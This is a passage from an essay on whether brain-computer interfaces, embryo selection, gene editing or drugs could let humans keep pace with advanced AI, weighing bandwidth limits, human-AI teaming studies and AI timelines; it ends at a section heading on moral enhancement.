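Merge Labs, co-founded by Sam Altman, has far more money. In January 2026 it announced $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. In a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026), the company says it plans to "connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes". The molecules would be proteins in the neurons that make each cell's activity detectable by ultrasound. Ultrasound might also send signals into the brain. Rice (2025) explains in *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* that researchers can use gene delivery to make cells respond to focused sound.

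Parts of this already exist. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that two of Merge's founders had worked at Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that used ultrasound chips to image patients' brains. A third, Mikhail Shapiro, has spent years at Caltech developing ways to image and control cells with sound. Merge still has to combine these techniques in a human brain.

The proteins are the hardest part. Merge hasn't explained how it would get them into the brain, but Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy, in which doctors give cells new genetic instructions. No current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A healthy user who regretted the treatment could take off the headset, but might not be able to remove the new genes from their neurons.

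Core Memory reports that the first device might sit on the dura, the membrane that covers the brain, rather than in a headset. That would spare the brain tissue, but surgeons would still have to open the skull. One founder, Alex Blania, says the work will "probably take many years". Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, which draws on a report in Nature, gives a timeline of decades.

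### Through the blood vessels

Blood vessels reach almost every part of the brain, so some engineers use them as a route for electrodes. Synchron makes the Stentrode, a set of electrodes on a stent, the small mesh tube that doctors use to hold vessels open. Surgeons pass it up the jugular vein in the neck to a vessel near the brain area that controls movement. Paralysed people have used it to operate computers, and MedicalExpo reports that its signals stayed stable for a year.

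The Stentrode has therefore progressed much further in human testing than any nanoparticle has. But Yadav and colleagues point out that such devices still require surgery on a blood vessel, can't reach most regions of the brain, and can't target anything smaller than a millimetre. A stent needs a fairly wide vessel, and its electrodes stay on the inside of the vessel wall.

Thinner wires could go further. In 2005 the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás and colleagues proposed feeding a bundle of extremely fine wires into a blood vessel through a catheter. The blood would carry the wires into smaller and smaller branches until their tips lay close to neurons in many parts of the brain. The group guided platinum wires into vessels in tissue samples and detected activity from nearby neurons. Naam had a version of this idea in mind when he wrote about carbon nanotubes. But the wires would all have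 to leave through the same large vessel, and only a limited number can fit without blocking the blood, which limits how many places they can reach. A wire that stays in a small vessel for years might also cause a clot.

### How long anything can safely stay

Someone who merged with a machine at twenty might expect the link to work for sixty years. Yadav and colleagues injected discs directly into the brains of mice, without monocytes, and followed them for six months. The discs stayed in place and caused no visible damage, although the six-month group had only two mice. When the researchers injected the monocyte-disc hybrids into a vein, the signal had faded to background level by day 10. The team suggests making discs that detach from their cells on arrival, but discs delivered through the blood have not yet been shown to last.

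Magnetoelectric particles carry a more specific risk, because cobalt ferrite is toxic and only the shell keeps it away from the brain. Zhang and colleagues want to replace the cobalt ferrite with something safer, such as iron oxide. Ultrasound leaves no foreign material behind when used alone, and doctors have long used it to image babies in the womb. But a brain interface might expose the same tissue for hours every day, and the safety of long-term exposure is unclear, according to Zhang's review of ultrasound.

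### Nanorobots and the cloud

Kurzweil recommended "nanobots as brain extenders" in 2003, and in a 2014 talk he predicted that nanotechnology would connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to a synthetic one in the cloud. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a 2019 paper by Nuno Martins, Robert Freitas and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to work out what this would involve. It describes three kinds of robot that would enter through the bloodstream. One would sit inside neurons, another inside the glial cells that support them, and the third beside synapses, the connections between neurons. They would send up to 6 × 10¹⁶ bits per second to a supercomputer through optical fibres taking up about 30 cubic centimetres of the head.

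Nobody can build these robots. The design depends on engineers learning to make complex machines with close to atomic precision, and on the immune system tolerating enormous numbers of them. Putting one beside every synapse would take more than a hundred trillion robots. Yadav and colleagues' much simpler discs reached their target 14,000 at a time.

Even if someone could manufacture the robots, heat would be a problem. Suppose that sending one bit takes a picojoule, or a trillionth of a joule, which would be good for an optical link today. Sending 6 × 10¹⁶ bits per second would then take 60,000 watts, while the whole brain runs on about 20. Even if the robots were 3,000 times as efficient, they would double the heat that the blood must carry away. That efficiency wouldn't violate the laws of physics, since the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit is hundreds of millions of times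 lower than a picojoule. Powering the robots would add to the heat. Yadav and colleagues' discs set a record for devices small enough to travel in the blood, yet they convert only about 0.18 percent of the light that reaches them into electricity.

A useful link wouldn't need nearly so much data. Paradromics estimates that transcribed speech carries about 40 bits per second. Martins and colleagues propose roughly a thousand trillion times that rate. The heat objection therefore applies mainly to monitoring a whole brain, as Kurzweil's cloud neocortex might require, and much less to silent conversation with an AI system.

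AI might also do much of the engineering. In *Investing in Merge Labs*, OpenAI expects AI to speed up Merge Labs' research, and if it does, the slow progress of the past decade may not continue. But an AI system that could invent a safe, swallowable interface would probably have overtaken human engineers already. People who used the interface would then have to catch up with AI, which is harder than keeping pace.

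## Whether a linked human could keep up with the machine alone

Even if engineers overcame all these obstacles and gave healthy people a safe, fast link to an AI system, those people would keep pace only if they worked about as well through the link as the AI system did alone. Musk assumes that slow communication holds them back. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said when explaining Neuralink's purpose. "It's just too slow."

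### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024), neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second, whichever part of the body they use. They argue that fingers are therefore not what slows people down.

Their method counts only the differences that matter to a task. When an expert typist copies a manuscript, how hard they hit a key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. The typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister explains that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second,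 and ten yes-or-no choices are enough to pick one of them.

To check whether slow muscles explain the figure, Zheng and Meister looked at contests in which people take in information before they act on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. In 2023 Tommy Cherry studied his cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits per second, and another who memorized 1,467 ones and zeros in five minutes reached about 5.

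The senses are far faster. The light-detecting cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the brain uses roughly one bit in every 100 million it receives.

By the same calculation used for the typist, Card's participant conveys about 5 bits per second when he speaks through his implant at 56 words per minute. Zheng and Meister put ordinary speech at 13 bits per second, so a better implant could more than double his rate before he reached that pace. A healthy person who finds typing slow can get the same improvement by talking.

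Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that a better interface would let people do far more at once. People could do any one of about 1,000 things in the next second, so they feel as though they could do all of them at once if the interface allowed it. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes he used, so they suggest that he use a telephone instead.

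### Which parts of the estimate hold up

Ten bits per second is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 to 50 bits per second, including 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech, the latter from a study of 17 languages. Part of the spread comes from how much context researchers take into account. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how surprising each word in recorded conversations was, given the words before it, and found a rate of 13 bits per second for English. That is an average over casual talk, much of it filler, so some stretches of speech carry far more. But even at 50 bits per second, people would be very slow compared with a computer.

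*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) discusses a more basic objection, that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski replied to Zheng and Meister that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the case about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". The objection corrects a claim about human beings as a whole, but it does little for the argument for merging, since following a proof or supervising an AI system takes deliberate thought.

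Paradromics, a company that promotes high-capacity implants, estimates in *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* that human movement carries about 465 bits per second. The estimate is based on 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, sampled 10 times a second. It treats every joint as free to jump to any position, regardless of where it was a tenth of a second earlier. Real limbs move smoothly and together, which makes their positions partly predictable, so the true figure must be lower.

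Zheng and Meister suggest that a computer could describe a scene aloud to a blind person instead of sending images into the brain. Paradromics has a better point when it answers that reading about the Grand Canyon is not the same as seeing it. That is a good reason to build better implants for blind and paralysed people, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can keep up with AI.

The biggest uncertainty is why deliberate thought is so slow. A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to explain it. One simulated circuit reproduces many features of simple decisions with 2,000 neurons, and by Zheng and Meister's count, the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons to run 5,000 flies. Yet people pursue one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would shrink if people could have "1,000 thoughts in parallel".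 In the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. His caution is justified, because nobody can rule out a device that removes the limit until someone finds its cause. Such a device would have to change how the brain thinks, and no current implant is designed to do that.

### More electrodes and faster screens

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), Boxuan Jiang, a biomedical engineer in Shanghai, distinguishes between the number of signals an interface can record, the number of brain states software can tell apart, and the amount a person means to say. Adding electrodes increases the first and often helps with the second. The amount a person means to say grows much more slowly, because they still have to form a thought, choose it over the alternatives and stand by it.

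A sensitive enough speech implant might detect words that its owner was reading silently, or considering and about to reject. Transmitting these words would raise the data rate without letting the person say any more. Jiang therefore expects large gains at first, as implants bypass damaged nerves and make fewer errors, followed by diminishing returns.

Jiang admits that the evidence for this prediction has a gap. Zheng and Meister reviewed the information rates only of people using ordinary bodies, so the brain could carry a faster stream of plans or meanings that no one has measured. Jiang thinks a stream many times faster is unlikely. Mammals' brains have grown several thousandfold as they evolved, but the timing of their electrical rhythms has changed little, perhaps because brains have to stay in step with muscles. The best cursor scores with Neuralink's implant, at just over 10 bits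 per second, are also close to Zheng and Meister's figure. One task is limited evidence, but an implant user who far exceeded that figure on many different tasks would be good evidence for Musk's view.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who want governments to halt the development of advanced AI, discuss getting information into the brain in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that screens already carry information from the internet into the brain. A screen can show text much faster than anyone can read it, and the visual system is good at turning words into something the brain can use, so an implant that only delivered data faster would improve the part of the process that already works.

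To improve on reading, the implant would have to connect new knowledge to everything the person already believes and knows how to do. Soares and Yudkowsky don't think this is impossible, but they say scientists are far from understanding the "data format" of thought. They also worry that if neuroscientists began to work out that format, AI developers might use the partial discovery before anyone had built the implant.

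Skills are harder still. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to match the second pianist's hands, muscle control, past experience and way of correcting errors. Stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas, which don't depend on a particular pair of hands, would be easier to write.

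### What a slow part costs

A person who can't communicate or think much faster might still get a lot done by leaving most of the work to the machine. How much faster the pair becomes depends on how much of the work the person still does.

Let h be the share of a job that still happens at human speed, and let s be how many times faster the machine is at the rest. If the job would take a person one unit of time, the human part takes h and the machine's part takes (1 − h)/s. The pair is therefore faster than an unaided person by

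speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. The table applies it to a job that would take a person 1,000 hours, with a machine 1,000 times as fast.

| Share done at human speed | Hours for the whole job | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500.5 | 2 |
| 10% | 100.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 11.0 | 91 |
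| 0.1% | 2.0 | 500 |
| None | 1.0 | 1,000 |

A person who does a tenth of the work and leaves the rest to a linked machine gets about ten times as much done as they would alone, a large enhancement by ordinary standards. But the machine alone is still about a hundred times faster than the pair. Doubling the machine's speed, from 1,000 to 2,000 times a person's, would make the pair less than half a percent faster.

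The formula assumes that the person and the machine take turns. If they work at the same time, the job takes as long as the slower part. This at most halves the total time, but a person who did a thousandth of the work would then add no time.

The pair does much better when part of the task is waiting that neither can shorten. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 hours must still be spent waiting for cells to grow in a laboratory. The machine alone then needs about 101 hours. A pair in which the person does 1 percent of the work needs about 111, so keeping the person adds only about a tenth to the time. People may therefore keep up for longer in fields such as drug testing or construction than in mathematics or programming, where a machine rarely has to wait. This holds only until the machine finds a way to shorten the wait, for instance by simulating the cells.

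### De Garis's dilemma

Reducing the human share makes the pair faster, but then it is less true that a human is keeping up. According to the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy quoted under niplav's analysis, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued in 2005 that merging with computers was pointless because a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of the hybrid would be insignificant. The hybrid would be "negligibly different from a 'pure' AGI", meaning an artificial general intelligence with no human in it.

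Combined with the formula, this means that if the brain does much of the work, it will slow the hybrid down enough for rivals without a brain to overtake it. The hybrid can compete if the brain does very little, but mostly because it is an AI system.

The share of the work done at human speed may also be hard to reduce. niplav notes that as AI systems improve, they may use "increasingly alien abstractions" that someone has to translate into human concepts. That translation happens at human speed, so a better machine could leave a person who wants to follow along with more to do.

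One way to keep up is to make the human part itself faster and larger, with an extension built on the same principles as the brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought someone who grew in this way might stay roughly human. But they also reported the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that human minds evolved for a world very unlike a purely digital one, so people could stay competitive only by becoming very different from humans.

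De Garis's conclusion depends on the assumption that a human who does a small share of the processing plays a small role. A person who spends one hour choosing the purpose of a thousand-hour project does a thousandth of the work, but the project may still be theirs in the most important sense.

### People and AI against AI alone

A slow human partner might also be worth keeping if they improved the results. Early evidence from chess was encouraging. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the following year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In a 2005 tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Their strength was knowing which program to consult and when to trust it. Chess programs have since become so strong that even an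 expert can add very little.

Outside chess, the broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64 times the typical spread in scores (a measure called Hedges' g). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 on the same measure.

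The average combines two opposite results. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which people saw a problem along with an AI system's answer, then gave their own. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent. Together they were right 69 percent of the time, so the participants would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. When the task was to identify birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

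Margondai and colleagues describe a related failure among radiologists, whose average performance did not improve when they saw an AI system's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same scan.

These people could read the AI's answer on a screen but had trouble deciding whether to believe it, and a faster link wouldn't help with that. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit when the AI displayed its confidence or explained its answers. An implant might still help by letting people sense how sure the AI was and why, but no one has tested this.

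Most of the AI systems in the 2024 results predate today's language models and did little more than sort cases into categories. In over 95 percent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, and only three experiments gave each partner a separate part of the task in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out any task that neither partner could attempt alone. In open-ended work such as writing, the combination did better by 0.19, but with only 34 results that could be chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss also disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have expected newer AI to turn the loss into a gain.

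*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up that updates itself as new experiments appear, covers far more work with generative AI. On average, people with AI still beat people alone, by 0.53 across 1,955 results. But in the 171 results that also tested the AI by itself, the combination still did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.35. The margins of error overlap with those from 2024, so this loss may not have grown.

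The most encouraging recent result comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people who worked with a chatbot scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher than they did alone. They improved even on questions the chatbot could not answer by itself, and even when the chatbot was weaker than a typical person. In a second dataset, where the AI gave advice and people could not reply, they gained nothing on questions the AI got wrong. A two-way exchange seems to bring out something that neither side has alone, which is what advocates of merging hope for. But the comparison is with people working alone, and the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, which are far behind the best systems of late 2026. Although the study shows that a person can make a weak AI better, it leaves open whether a person can improve one that already outperforms them.

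### Decades or weeks

As AI improves, it will overtake people on one task after another. Judging by the experiments, a human partner will then start to hinder the AI on each of those tasks instead of helping it. Kurzweil and Shulman disagree greatly about how long human partners will remain useful.

Kurzweil, in the 2001 remark that Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, estimated that linked brains could keep up for a couple of additional decades. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, estimated that once AI can do any mental work that people can, the available enhancements would not let people keep up for "more than a few weeks or months". He expects AI systems to speed up AI research while brains stay much as they are, so that a human-AI cyborg becomes "basically" an AI system.

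Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI improves. An enhancement multiplies a person's ability by a fixed amount, while AI's ability keeps doubling. A tenfold enhancement offsets about 3.3 doublings, since 2^3.3 is about 10. If AI's ability doubles every two years, the pace Zheng and Meister assume for computing power, the enhancement lasts six or seven years. Lasting two decades at that pace would take a thousandfold enhancement. If AI does its own research and its ability doubles every month as a result, a tenfold enhancement lasts a little over three months. Ability isn't really a single number that doubles, but the calculation shows why a bigger enhancement adds so little time once AI is improving quickly.

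By the end of 2026 the evidence favours the shorter estimates. Even in mathematics, the best people are no longer safely ahead of AI. The process behind Shulman's estimate has also begun. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones implies that its models already help to build their successors and that a two-week delay matters. Brain implants are developing more slowly. The fastest speech implants make far fewer errors than they did in 2023 but are no faster. By McConaghy's forecast, implants have between a few months and a little over seven years to spread from a few dozen patients to most of humanity.

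Soares and Yudkowsky compare enhancing humans to keep pace with AI to enhancing horses in 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but nobody could have built one before racing cars existed, even with a twenty-year head start, because a living body is so much harder to redesign than a machine. They think even a successful interface would not be enough. If a person learned to control ten computers at once by thought, an AI system could control a million and do it ten thousand times faster. They call the project of keeping up "doomed" but still favour making people smarter, in the hope that smarter people would find a way out of the danger.

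The analogy is persuasive about the order in which the technologies will arrive. It is less persuasive about whether anyone has to race, because governments could limit how fast AI improves, which they did not do with cars. All of these estimates assume that AI development continues without much restraint.

### Whether the person could just set the goals

An advocate can accept all of this and give up on matching the machine's speed. The human would only decide what the hybrid should aim for, and the machine would do the rest. Under the formula, a pair that needs one hour of human direction in a thousand-hour job is still at least half as fast as the machine alone.

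But stating a goal doesn't require an implant. At 10 bits per second, a person can convey 600 bits in a minute, or about 120 words of typed English, which is enough for a fairly detailed instruction. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed woman controlling a robotic exoskeleton by saying "Siri: sip beer" and letting the machine work out the movements. As Shulman observes, speech would also be enough for a much more capable AI that was trying to help.

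It is harder to know what to ask for and whether the machine has done it. Someone who tells an AI system to cure a disease may later have to choose between treatments whose effects no human team can work out. An early reply to Musk in The Conversation raised this problem, suggesting that people might start with a useful role in brain-machine systems, such as checking that decisions are ethical, but that there would be less reason to include them as the machines improved. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes dividing the work by demonstrated ability, with rules for when to accept an AI's recommendation automatically and when a person must review it, so that nobody is "ceremonially 'in the loop'". This is sensible for a laboratory, but if the AI were better at everything, the same rules would leave people reviewing very little unless they insisted on a say for its own sake.

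In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) tries to show formally that a brain-computer interface alone can't let a person keep up with AI that grows exponentially. In Kitamura's model, a decision counts as a person's own only if their brain does the thinking that makes their consent valid. The brain can hand other work to a machine, but it still has to process whatever passes between them, and its natural capacity limits how much it can process. This limits how much a person can validly consent to, however powerful the machine becomes, and exponentially growing AI eventually exceeds that limit.

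The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about where consent happens. Clark and Chalmers would reject that assumption, because on their view a machine outside the skull can be part of someone's mind. A person could then consent with the help of an exocortex, and the ceiling would rise as the exocortex grew. But this brings back de Garis's point, because if the machine does nearly all the thinking behind a decision, we can call the decision human only if we already accept that the machine is part of the person.

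An implant could still help someone who wanted to understand a decision before approving it. Suppose a machine finishes a job in an hour and its owner needs ten more hours to understand what it did. No existing implant doubles the speed of understanding, but one that did would cut the total from eleven hours to six, compared with one hour for a rival who approved the result without reading it.

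## Raising human intelligence through biology

A faster link between brain and computer does little for someone limited by the speed of their own thinking. Some people who worry about AI would therefore rather improve the brain itself, through genes or drugs, than implant machines in it. Naam defended this approach in *More Than Human*, and parents can already buy an early form of it. In December 2026, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* covered Nucleus Genomics, an American company that offers predictions about embryos' future traits, including intelligence.

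### How much embryo selection could add

In in vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize several eggs outside the body and usually transfer one embryo to the womb. With embryo selection, a laboratory first reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects that many genetic variants seem to have on a trait. The parents then pick the embryo with the highest score, without any change to its DNA.

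Two numbers determine how far the chosen embryo should come out above an average one:

expected gain = spread of predicted scores among the embryos × expected best of n draws.

The spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. The other number is how many standard deviations above average the highest-scoring of n embryos is expected to score, if the scores follow a bell curve. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

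Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos, so the best of ten would gain about 11.5 points (7.5 × 1.54). A blog post about their paper, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), compares this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. The post calls the assumption conservative because the standard deviation of IQ among siblings is 7 to 11 points. But siblings' IQs also differ for non-genetic reasons, which DNA tests could not detect.

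The assumption looks less conservative when compared with what genetic scores can predict. Siblings show half the genetic variance of the population. If a score explains R² of the variation in IQ, and IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, the standard deviation of predicted IQ among sibling embryos is about 15 × √(R²/2). For this to reach 7.5 points, the score would have to explain half of all variation in IQ.

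Nucleus reports that its newest model explains about 19 percent of the variation in IQ, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. The company estimates that the highest and lowest of ten embryos differ by 14.3 points, and that the highest is about 7.2 points above an average embryo. The geneticist Sasha Gusev is more pessimistic in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He used a large study of siblings to estimate that any score of this type could explain at most 14 percent, and he gave 4.9 percent for a score published in 2022.

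| Predictor | Variation explained | Spread (IQ points) | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19% | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Gusev's upper limit | 14% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Score published in 2022 | 4.9% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Nucleus's figure is above Gusev's supposed maximum, possibly because the intelligence tests are noisy. Large genetic studies often use tests that take a few minutes, and genes can't predict a volunteer's lucky guesses, so a limit based on such tests may be too low for intelligence itself. Predictors have also improved since 2019, when *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani et al.) put the gain at only about 2.5 points.

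Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain in intelligence. *How to Make Superbabies*, which favours genetic enhancement, estimates a gain of 6 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, 10.5 from a hundred and 11.5 from two hundred. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, five embryos is a more realistic number for an IVF patient than ten. Infertile couples, who have the most reason to use IVF, often produce fewer.

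These gains are predictions, because nobody has followed selected children long enough to check the scores. Karavani and colleagues checked scores for height in 28 large families with grown children, and in most of them the child with the top score was not the tallest. Gusev points out that a person's IQ result changes by 8 points on average when they retake the test a month later. Parents would therefore have no way of noticing a 7-point gain in one child, though an average gain of that size could still matter across a million children.

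The scores also depend on the population and period studied. Most are based on people of European ancestry and give noisier predictions for everyone else, as Porneso (2026) explains in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*. To illustrate the effect of period, Porneso imagines a score based on how much schooling women received in the sixteenth century, which would predict nothing about women today. Children born now will grow up among AI systems that the people in the genetic studies never had.

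The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that the evidence did not justify offering this kind of screening to patients. In September 2026, an advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

### Iterated selection and gene editing

Iterated embryo selection, which Shulman described in 2009, would get past the plateau by repeating the selection. Scientists would choose the highest-scoring embryos, take stem cells from them and grow these into eggs and sperm within about six months. They would combine the eggs and sperm into new embryos and start over. Ten rounds would take about five years, whereas ten ordinary human generations take about 250. *Iterated embryo selection* suggests that the method could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations,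 which for IQ are 15 points each.

The main technical obstacle is turning human stem cells into working eggs and sperm, which researchers have managed in mice. Inbreeding is another, because each round crosses the descendants of the same few embryos. Shulman and Bostrom suggest starting with many donors, but the child would then be less closely related to the parents who raise it, and fewer parents might want one. Researchers also fitted the scores to ordinary people, and repeated selection would favour the scores' errors along with what they get right. Nobody knows whether an embryo with a predicted IQ of 200 would grow into an unusually clever person or an ill one.

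Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. This makes most sense for a disease such as sickle cell anaemia, which is caused by a known mutation in one gene. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, each with a very small effect. Porneso gives figures for height, where one copy of a helpful variant adds between 0.1 and 1 millimetre. If each copy added half a millimetre, an editor would have to change both copies at 50 places to add 5 centimetres.

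Editors would also need to know which variants to change. Selection can use a variant that has no effect of its own, as long as children usually inherit it together with one that does, but editing that variant would achieve nothing. Porneso writes that almost all the variants in today's scores are in stretches of DNA with no known function, and that researchers find it hard to establish which ones have an effect.

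Each edit may also alter DNA somewhere else by mistake. If the chance of a harmful off-target change were 1 percent per edit, only about 13 percent of embryos would escape one after 200 edits.

Even the intended changes could have unwanted effects, since one variant often influences several traits. So far, higher genetic scores for intelligence mostly go with better health, which is reassuring about small changes. But Gusev describes a finding that should worry anyone planning large changes. Geneticists can separate a variant's apparent effect in a child who inherits it from its apparent effect when only the parents carry it. For intelligence, a 2022 study found a correlation of about −0.59 between the two, so variants that seemed to help when the child inherited them tended to look harmful when only the parents carried them. Gusev doubts that the variants really work in opposite directions.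 He suspects some confounding that nobody yet understands, which could also distort the genetic scores.

Choosing among a couple's own embryos is the safest of these methods, because it produces a child they could have had anyway, but it also raises intelligence the least.

### Drugs for people who are already adults

None of this would do much for people already alive. Shulman notes that much of the variation in people's cognitive abilities comes from early brain development, which makes it difficult to improve adult brains by a large amount. Adults can take stimulants, which are modern versions of Clynes and Kline's psychic energizers.

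Drugs have small measured effects on cognition in healthy people. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled results from experiments on three drugs. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, by 0.12. Dextroamphetamine showed no significant benefit. An improvement of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points on an IQ scale, but the experiments mostly tested memory and attention, and the effect of a dose wears off within a day.

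These three drugs may make people worse at harder problems. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 volunteers one of the drugs or a placebo and asked them to fill an imaginary knapsack with the most valuable items it could carry. On the drugs, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but they chose their moves less well. Those who had done better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate, so stimulants are a poor way to improve a good researcher, though they may help a tired driver.

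### Competing with AI or deciding how to build it

Genetic enhancement is hopeless as a way to compete with AI unless AI development nearly stops. A child conceived in December 2026 will turn twenty in 2047, thirteen years after the latest date in McConaghy's forecast for superintelligence. Iterated selection would add several years of laboratory work before the pregnancy began. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

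Biological enhancement might have a better chance of helping people decide how to build AI than of helping them keep pace with it. They would only need to make fewer mistakes before a superintelligence exists, not match one. Shulman thinks cognitive enhancement could help in this way if it were widespread before AI reached human level, and that the benefit would have to come mainly from better early decisions, such as giving the first powerful systems the right goals. Soares and Yudkowsky favour making people smarter for a similar reason.

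A small rise in average intelligence would greatly increase the number of exceptionally intelligent people. If everyone's IQ rose by 7 points, about four times as many people would score above 145. Research on making AI safe may depend on a few difficult insights, and more people would then be capable of having them. More intelligent groups may also cooperate better. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) had volunteers repeatedly play a game in which each could gain by betraying the other. Cooperation rose over time in the groups with higher intelligence test scores and fell in those with lower ones. This gives some hope that rival AI developers could agree to slow down, though they would have much more to gain from cheating than students playing for small sums.

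The timetable is just as bad for this aim, since a child conceived today cannot advise on decisions made in 2030. Shulman accepts this and says that genetic engineering matters only for bets that AI will take a long time. Soares and Yudkowsky want to gain that time by halting AI research, and in If Anyone Builds It they call human augmentation "no substitute" for a halt. During a thirty-year halt, selected children could grow up, study the problem and help decide when and how to start again. But most of the benefit would come from the halt itself, since governments able to enforce it would already have removed the immediate danger. It would also have to last far longer than the labs' voluntary delays in 2026, which lasted days or weeks.

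Smarter people might also speed up AI. Shulman and Bostrom call human capital "a major input to scientific progress", and AI research is part of that progress. niplav had the same worry about implants, but implants could at least go to safety researchers first, whereas nobody can decide an embryo's future career. Ishii (2026) warns in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* that selected children may disappoint their parents, partly because they will make their own choices. A girl whose parents hoped she would make AI safe might join the lab that is racing hardest, or not work on AI at all. A halt to AI development would weaken this objection too, if it lasted beyond her education.

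Intelligence does not guarantee good judgement. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviewed research on people's tendency to judge evidence in favour of what they already believe, and found that more intelligent people were hardly less prone to it. A brilliant engineer convinced that only their own company can be trusted with superintelligence would be better than most people at defending that belief.

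### The case for moral enhancement

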